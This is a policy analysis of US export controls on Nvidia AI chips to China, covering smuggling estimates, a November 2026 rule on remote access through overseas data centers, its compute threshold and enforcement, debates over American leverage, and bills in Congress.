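The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if they were all Hopper chips, or about 1.8 million at Colossus 2's efficiency. Part of the evidence comes from customs records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. China classifies imports by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies exports by where it ships them. A Taiwanese server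 that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures for Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for China.

Ordinary servers also take such routes, so the gap alone does not prove smuggling. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost. Most of them can't be servers with the RTX Pro 5500 cards that comply with US rules, since eight of those cards cost less than $100,000. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. But Blackwell servers can't be distinguished from Hopper servers by an average price. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip supply chain, also bases its larger estimate partly on private sources.

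AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) carries a Reuters story based on more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures. It describes projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia chips. That total includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects were only plans. The chips were H100s, H200s and H800s, all from the Hopper generation. The documents therefore suggest that Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia hardware, but they do little to show that anyone trained on Blackwell.

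DeepSeek's software is a better clue, because the Nvidia version of DeepInfer, which DeepSeek published in October, works only on Blackwell chips. The company's engineers almost certainly had some to test it on. However, DeepInfer runs finished models, and a few rented servers would have been enough to develop it.

The US government believes that Chinese developers train on the best US chips. In the November rule, as Johnson quotes it, BIS wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to "train advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) The quoted sentence states a purpose and does not identify a model or a data center, though officials may have unpublished intelligence.

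Blackwell chips are several times as fast as the H200, so large developers with access to them had a strong reason to use them for training runs that would otherwise take months. Some leading Chinese models were therefore probably trained at least partly on Blackwell. Probably not all of them were, because Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's chips. A rental contract that named the chips and the training run, or a developer's own account of its hardware, would be much stronger evidence than the trade figures.

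### What the rule requires

BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

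The central provision applies worldwide. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

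This is closer to a condition on the hardware, though some press reports describe it as treating remote access as an export. BIS controls where the chips go and what their owner does with them, and a Chinese engineer does not need a license to log in from Beijing. Representative Michael Lawler argued that controls on physical exports did not cover remote access, and the House has passed his bill to extend export controls to it.

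The rule closes several ways around the threshold:

- An operator cannot stay below it by dividing its chips among linked sites. Data centers count together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole.
- An operator that imports chips for other customers and later switches them to Chinese ones needs a license for the change, even if it bought the chips secondhand.
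- Putting the American-controlled chips into a foreign-made server does not take them out of the rule, however small their share of its value.

The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show a user. This could matter to a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on such systems.

A separate provision now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The two provisions overlap, as these examples show.

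| Data center | Chips for Chinese companies | License for new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | None | Yes, because of the country |
| American company, in Malaysia | None | No, if the exporter reports the sale |
| American company, in Malaysia | 1,000 H200s | Yes, because of the customers |
| Japanese company, in Japan | 500 H200s | No |
| Japanese company, in Japan | 1,000 H200s | Yes, because of the customers |

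The rule also narrows the ways foreign factories can make advanced chips for designers the US government has not approved. And it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The repeal removes a control on exports of model weights, so that control no longer applies when a Chinese company brings home the weights of a model it lawfully trained abroad.

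### Which parts take 90 days

The rule gives 90 days only to data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's description of the text. They have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. This differs from Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which says the rule takes effect in 90 days, and from Johnson, who gives the 90 days to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. New shipments have needed licenses since November 19, except for qualifying shipments already on their way, which have until December 21, according to *US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026) from AIAIAI.FYI, a news summary site.

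An existing provider that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips, but weaker for one that has all the chips it needs. In the rule, BIS also takes positions on whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls these positions contestable. Operators may therefore worry about past contracts as well as future supplies.

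### How small the threshold is

The H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so an operator providing H200s to Chinese companies crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with the 758th chip. With B300s, at 54,000 TPP each, it would cross the threshold with the 223rd. Three of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, with 216 chips in total, would stay just below it.

The 758 H200s would fill about 95 servers and draw a little under a megawatt, not counting cooling. A Chinese startup can therefore still rent enough chips for research or a modest service.

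It could even train a model the size of DeepSeek's R1, though slowly. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out the corrections. A model with 37 billion active weights, trained on, say, 15 trillion tokens, would need 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H200s would do 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and finish in a little over four months. The largest models have grown many times over since R1 came out in January 2025, so a developer that wanted to compete with them would need far more chips in one place.

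Spreading the chips over many small sites would not help much with training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It could work for inference, since each site can serve its own users. But if the operator moved users from a busy site to another, BIS might count the sites as linked. Keeping the whole million H100-equivalents under the threshold would take more than 1,300 unlinked data centers.

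Nvidia had already set a looser limit of its own. In early November, it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). If revenue is proportional to the number of chips, a provider with 10,000 H200s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's limit, more than six times as many as BIS now allows without a license.

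### The H200 policy stayed in place

The November rule did not withdraw the January policy on H200 sales to China. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include a withdrawal, and BIS wrote the January policy for sales to users in China or Macau, while the November rule is aimed at data centers in other countries.

The wording of the new worldwide provision also covers a large data center inside China, but exporters already needed a license to send H200s there, so this adds little in practice. Nvidia decided to stop shipping the chips in the same week, though nothing in the list of changes required it to. According to AsiaOne, Reuters wrote that the halt raised doubts about the future of what it called a special licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing.

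Still, the rule could make the H200 more valuable to Chinese developers. When a company could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, H200s on the mainland were its second choice for training. If it loses the rented chips, the H200 may be the best Nvidia chip it can legally use in large numbers. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s that were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, and Nvidia resumed sales of those it still owned, they would replace about 60% of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

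### Lost sales

The investment bank Jefferies estimates that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year. That is 10% to 14% of Nvidia's data center revenue if sales continue at the October quarter's rate. It is also far more than the H200 was earning in China.

How much of this Nvidia loses depends on whether other customers want the chips. If American and European customers are waiting for deliveries, Nvidia can send them the Blackwell chips that would have gone to Malaysia, and it mostly loses time and bargaining power. If demand weakens, the missing customers will matter more. Supporters of the rule can also reply that its purpose is to limit Chinese AI training, so some lost sales are a sign that it works.

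Data center operators in Southeast Asia have fewer ways to adapt. They have already paid for buildings and power connections, and now their ordinary customers' chips need licenses too. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since the rule. Some of it may move to American operators in the same countries, because those operators are exempt from the country-based requirement. That would reduce Nvidia's lost sales but would not help the local companies.

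### Enforcement

An official can count the servers in a Malaysian data center, but can learn who rents them only from the operator's records. Even then, a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary with no obvious link to China. BIS therefore requires data centers and exporters to check their customers, including who indirectly owns them. Because the license requirement depends on what the seller knows, a careless or dishonest seller has some room to avoid asking.

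The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department says it opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's sites. Seventeen months later, the US Justice Department was still conducting a criminal investigation, and Singapore had been looking into possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia.

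Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, told Reuters that Washington should examine who uses the computing power and for what, not just who buys the chips on paper. The new rule moves in that direction. It should be easier to enforce against the largest data centers, because a site with tens of thousands of Blackwell chips needs regular deliveries, repairs and loans, and few suppliers want to risk their access to American technology for one customer.

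Early reports suggest that this pressure works faster than investigations. According to a Chosun Biz report that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. These are secondhand reports from the rule's first two weeks, and shipments may recover once BIS starts issuing licenses.

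Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. The rule may also make smuggling more profitable, because companies that have lost their rented chips will pay more for illegal ones. Mainland sellers were already asking over 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server before the rule.

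### Would customers turn to Huawei?

In the investment column *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) argues that the controls may give Huawei, Cambricon and others something that subsidies never could. This is presumably customers with no alternative. Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad also keep writing software for CUDA, and they have less reason to maintain that software if they must move the work to China.

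For the next year or so, however, Huawei could not supply them. Replacing a million H100-equivalents would take about 2 million Ascend 950DTs, six times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's chips were already selling out before the rule, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production more than demand does, so extra demand would mostly raise prices at first.

The objection is stronger over several years. Higher prices and guaranteed sales would help Chinese memory makers pay for new factories, and developers would have more reason to improve Huawei's software. The rule's supporters would have to show that slowing Chinese training now is worth strengthening China's chip industry later.

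### China's response and the first weeks

China had begun to object before BIS filed the rule. On November 13, *Would Jensen Huang's fall dent China's AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) reported that China had dismissed the spying allegations around Huang's resignation as "purely unsubstantiated" and accused the United States of using them as a pretext for "technology blockades". Analysts told Ng that Chinese AI companies might come under more pressure in the short term but that the shock could speed up work on domestic chips. Chinese experts also said it could speed up that work in *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), published the same day in the state-run Global Times.

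On the day BIS filed the rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time in 2026. He said that the United States had "a very good relationship with China right now". The two governments were keeping a fragile trade truce, which gave both a reason to avoid a larger dispute.

Huang was back at Nvidia by December 4, but Nanos and colleagues did not expect his return to restore the earlier arrangements. Senators were considering bills that would let Congress review chip licenses for China and have the Commerce Department track AI chips after their sale. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the definition of linked data centers to be among the main issues for industry.

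SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would fit the threshold, since small foreign sites are more useful for inference than for training. But it would nearly reverse Beijing's plan from July, when officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference and accepted Nvidia's only for training. Companies that moved their training home would need more H200s, or far more Ascend 950DTs than Huawei can yet make.

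## The dispute over what leverage the United States has left

American AI chips can give Washington leverage over China in three ways:

- Denial means withholding the chips to keep Chinese companies short of computing power.
- Dependence means selling enough of them to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's hardware and software, so that a later cutoff would hurt.
- Bargaining means trading licenses for something Washington wants, such as reliable exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, which China dominates.

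These aims conflict because every chip that Washington sells to create dependence also adds to the computing power it wants to deny China. How much this weakens denial depends on the number of chips, with each H200 counting as one H100-equivalent. China's chipmakers will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while American data centers will gain about 11.5 million if they receive half of Nvidia's output.

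| H200s added in 2026 | China's total gain (millions of H100-equivalents) | American gain relative to China's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 10.5 times |
| 122,000, the most that Nvidia's sales by late October imply | 1.2 | 9.4 times |
| 200,000, Beijing's reported limit | 1.3 | 8.8 times |
| 750,000, the number Washington had licensed by May | 1.85 | 6.2 times |
| 3 million, the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario | 4.1 | 2.8 times |

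The table leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The actual sales barely changed the balance, but selling three million chips would have cut the American advantage by nearly three quarters. Washington had licensed almost four times as many chips as Beijing was reportedly willing to let in, so in 2026 Beijing restricted the H200 more tightly than Washington did.

The calculation assumes that H200s add to China's supply without replacing Chinese chips. That is realistic as long as Huawei can sell everything it makes. Analysts quoted in Cao's *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei* also expected the H200 to add computing power without directly threatening domestic chips.

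But if Huawei loses no sales to Nvidia, selling H200s does little to hold back China's chip industry. If Chinese chips became plentiful and every two H200s replaced one H100-equivalent of Ascend chips, selling 100,000 H200s would add only 50,000 H100-equivalents to China's total, and Huawei would sell about 100,000 fewer Ascend 950DTs. Selling H200s would therefore hurt Huawei most after China's severe shortage ended, when withholding them would matter less anyway. During a shortage, sales can still keep Chinese engineers writing software for CUDA.

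### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

Jensen Huang has long argued for looser export controls. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. This position would allow sales to China as long as the United States stayed ahead.

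Huang and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that selling older chips would earn money for Nvidia and the government and make Chinese companies dependent on American software, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Brookings describes the aim as getting Chinese companies "hooked" on weaker Nvidia chips so that they would not develop good ones of their own.

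Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China's AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025) gave this strategy a mixed forecast. Counterpoint thought Nvidia could win back 10% to 25% of the market, depending on how many H200s Beijing let companies buy. But it also expected the H200 to push Chinese chipmakers to improve faster, because they would be competing with a product their customers could buy.

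Even if the strategy worked, it would give Washington limited leverage. An H200 keeps working after Washington stops issuing licenses, so a cutoff would mainly affect new purchases, repairs and software updates. Cutting off sales also gives buyers a reason to find another supplier, as Washington's restriction of the H20 did in April 2025.

The government's reversal three months later created another problem. Zongyuan Zoe Liu argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that China has learned that Washington will back down, which "reduces the leverage of future controls". Brookings thinks Beijing learned that Washington will cut off chips it has already approved. Both could be right, in which case the H20 episode made American promises to sell chips and threats to withhold them less credible.

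### Keeping China short of chips

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks chip controls are the only US policy that can slow China's progress in AI. McGuire argues that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves chips as the main American advantage. According to TechRepublic, McGuire told Reuters in May that selling more chips to Chinese buyers would leave fewer for American companies and shrink the US lead.

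McGuire argues that selling older chips does not avoid the problem, because Chinese companies can combine large numbers of them to train leading models. With a larger supply, they could also build data centers around the world that compete with American ones. According to IFP, the two million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by January would provide about as much computing power as an AI lab the size of OpenAI has.

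McGuire is right that more chips for China mean a smaller American lead, but Nvidia sold so few that the effect was slight. Whether American companies get fewer chips as a result depends on what else Nvidia's suppliers could have made. The January rule bars sales that would delay American orders, but Nvidia still used scarce parts and factory time for the Chinese orders. IFP reports that Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s before pausing production in early March to wait for Beijing. By November, 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, where neither American nor Chinese companies could use them.

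Analysts also disagree about the value of the lead. Brookings argues that Chinese officials care more about spreading capable AI through the economy than about having the best model, and that a delay of a few months may matter little to most businesses. Michael Horowitz, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more worried about military competition, which could peak sooner than the commercial race. He notes that many US military leaders believe Xi wants China to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. If they are right, even a temporary delay could be valuable.

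Smuggling and rented chips also weaken US efforts to deny China chips. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips reaching China, although their published evidence is mostly about trade through Asia. If they are right, many restricted chips would still reach China even with tighter controls on Malaysia or Singapore.

### The argument that Nvidia has already lost the market

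Brookings said in June that Chinese authorities would not let companies return to Nvidia even if they wanted to. It cites Beijing's distrust of Washington and China's ability to work around weaker hardware by designing models to suit Chinese chips and by stacking circuits instead of shrinking them. It also quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and weaken the incentive to improve Chinese software.

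Brookings recognizes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would rather not depend on Huawei for chips, because it competes with them in cloud computing and AI. But Brookings doubts that this gives them enough reason to rely on Nvidia, whose supply Washington could cut off at any time.

Wang and Delach found support for Brookings' account in Chinese state media and other commentary close to the government. Some writers wanted China to buy H200s because the shortage of computing power was holding back AI. Others warned that Nvidia's chips might contain security flaws, tie developers to CUDA, and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers when those companies needed orders and experience. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued that temporarily loosening US policy could not restore trust. Wang and Delach conclude that many Chinese analysts put domestic control ahead of getting the fastest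 chip.

These articles are better evidence of what officials want companies to think than of what companies want. *Security woes may loom over H200 in China* (Ma, 2025), published in the state-run China Daily, quoted industry experts who warned that security concerns might limit demand. But within weeks, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips.

IFP agrees that Beijing will protect its chipmakers whatever Washington does, for example by telling public bodies to buy Chinese chips, but it reaches the opposite conclusion to Huang's. It argues that if Huawei has guaranteed customers either way, selling H200s will barely slow the Chinese industry, and the United States will give up computing power without making China much more dependent on American chips.

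### Did the controls create China's chip industry?

Chinese companies were already designing AI chips before the United States imposed its controls in October 2022. Critics of the controls often say that Washington created its own competitor by forcing Chinese companies to make their own chips, which is wrong if taken literally. In 2014 the Chinese government published a national plan for the chip industry and set up an investment fund that raised about 139 billion yuan. A second fund, in 2019, raised about 204 billion yuan. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, also aimed to replace foreign components. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, and Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon were also designing AI chips before the controls.

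However, the United States had begun restricting Chinese technology companies before 2022. Liu points to a near-total ban in April 2018 on sales of American components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Brookings says Huawei developed its own chip technology in response to the restrictions that began in 2019. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. The 2014 and 2015 plans predate these measures, but the second investment fund and Huawei's later work may have been partly a response to them.

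Before the United States imposed export controls in October 2022, China had chip designers and government money, but Nvidia had most of the customers. The controls did not immediately change that, because Chinese companies moved first to Nvidia's weaker H800 and H20. Chinese chipmakers probably reached a majority of the market in the first half of 2026, after Washington had restricted the H20 and Beijing had told companies not to buy it. Counterpoint Research reported that Chinese officials had also barred ByteDance from using additional Nvidia chips in new data centers.

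Export restrictions on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei more customers, but restrictions on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory limited how many chips it could make for them. Together, the controls could therefore have increased China's determination to make chips while reducing the number it made.

To separate the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's plans, researchers would need to know how many Chinese chips the large internet companies had already intended to buy before October 2022. They would also need to know when Beijing decided to favor domestic chips, and whether officials would have done so if Nvidia had remained a reliable supplier. Huawei's internal budgets could show how much of its spending on Ascend depended on customers it gained because of the controls.

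China has built a strong industry in older types of chips, which the controls mostly leave alone, so state support can work without an American ban. But those chips are much easier to make, so the comparison is rough. Chinese internet companies' large orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards suggest that many would have kept buying its better chips if both governments had let them. The controls probably brought Chinese chipmakers important customers sooner than Beijing's plans alone would have, but nobody knows how much sooner.

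### What Beijing's refusal and approvals show

Beijing kept licensed H200s out of China for months, even though Chinese companies wanted them. Brookings saw this as evidence that the United States had lost the market. But TechRepublic reported that some in Washington who opposed the sales were celebrating the delays, which kept the chips out as effectively as an American ban.

Beijing's approvals in January and July weaken the claim that China no longer needs American chips. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from the German research institute MERICS, calls the January approvals "a reality check" for Beijing's AI chip ambitions. It also cites Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that imports could relieve pressure on AI research. Brookings published its commentary before the July decision, but a defender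 of its view could answer that a small quota for training falls far short of reopening the market.

A simple calculation can explain why Beijing might refuse the chips and later admit some of them. Let G be what China gains from importing chips, mainly faster AI development. Let L be the loss if Washington later cuts off the supply, including the damage to Chinese chipmakers that lost customers in the meantime, and let p be the probability of a cutoff. Imports are worthwhile for Beijing if

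G > p × L

The H20 episode raised p. A small quota limits L because companies still have to buy Chinese chips for most of their work. Reserving the imports for training raises G because Chinese chips are weakest at training. Beijing adopted roughly this policy in July. Counterpoint Research had suggested the same split the previous December, with Nvidia's chips for training and Chinese chips for inference.

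The Chinese government's refusal shows that it could tolerate the shortage, at least for a while, but not that the shortage was harmless to Chinese companies. Washington therefore has more power over what Chinese developers can do than over what their government decides.

The US rule on remote access could make Beijing either more or less willing to accept H200s, because it raises both the value of having the chips in China and the risk that Washington will withdraw access again.

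### Chips in the talks between Trump and Xi

Bargaining with chips requires Beijing to want them and Washington to hold them back until it gets something in return. The H200 policy met neither condition well. Horowitz called Trump's December 2025 decision a "unilateral concession" and warned that China might reject the H200 and ask for Blackwell chips instead. The 25% charge on the sales raised money for the US government but required nothing of Beijing.

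The administration had tried to use chips in trade talks before. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included renewed H20 sales in a deal on rare-earth magnets. Beijing then told companies not to buy the H20, so any concession it made for the chip probably did not reflect a strong desire for it.

The United States can still use its export rules as a bargaining chip. After Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the White House announced that China would suspend new controls on rare earths and that the United States would suspend for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Trump said the two leaders had also discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The exchange shows that China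 wanted relief from some American restrictions, but not what it would have conceded for access to the H200.

Chips were a minor topic at the May 2026 summit, but Senate Democrats still saw a risk that Trump would trade away the export controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that they pressed him on the issue when he and Xi met again in September.

In November, the administration tightened its controls just before another Trump trip to Asia. Wright (2026), in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, describes an effort to cut off Chinese access without ruining American companies' business abroad. The timing might have given Trump something to offer Xi, since BIS could soften the rule after the comment period. Or the rule might have been a response to the scandal over Nvidia, unconnected to the talks.

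If Washington treats the controls as negotiable, it may also find it harder to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their sales for security reasons. Dutch and Japanese companies would give up business in China while the White House could still trade away its own restrictions.

### The bills in Congress

As of December 9, the House's final version of the annual defense bill included three bills that would write some of the restrictions into law, and lawmakers expected to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

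| Bill | Main provisions | Likely effect on leverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, addresses remote access and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Stronger denial, but less for a president to offer in a bargain |
| Chip Security Act | Has the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Stronger denial if it reduces smuggling |
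| Match Act | Restricts sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China | Slower growth in Chinese chip production |

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block individual licenses for the H200, though it would not ban the chip outright (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Chinese buyers would therefore have another reason to doubt that supplies would continue.

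The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced all three bills earlier in the year. Nvidia was the biggest opponent of the two that deal directly with chips, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. An industry group that includes Nvidia argued that the measures could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House support to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

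Opposition became harder to sustain in November, after Huang confirmed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese agent. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed she was an agent and had never given her confidential information. At the same hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Shortly before the hearing, Scott had approved adding the three bills to the defense package. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also supports the bills.

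The package still has to pass both chambers, and Trump has to sign it. The White House had not commented on the bills as of early November. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a much better chance of becoming law than they would on their own.

The Chip Security Act could make it harder to keep China dependent on Nvidia. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and state media warned that someone might track foreign chips or shut them down. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. A legal requirement to track chips would seem to confirm part of that fear, even if the tracking only reported a chip's location. Nvidia has already said it will require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

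The Match Act targets Chinese chip production instead. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China. It also covers Japan's Tokyo Electron, whose etching machines Chinese memory makers can still buy. Losing access to those machines could slow their production of high-bandwidth memory. In July, China denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).
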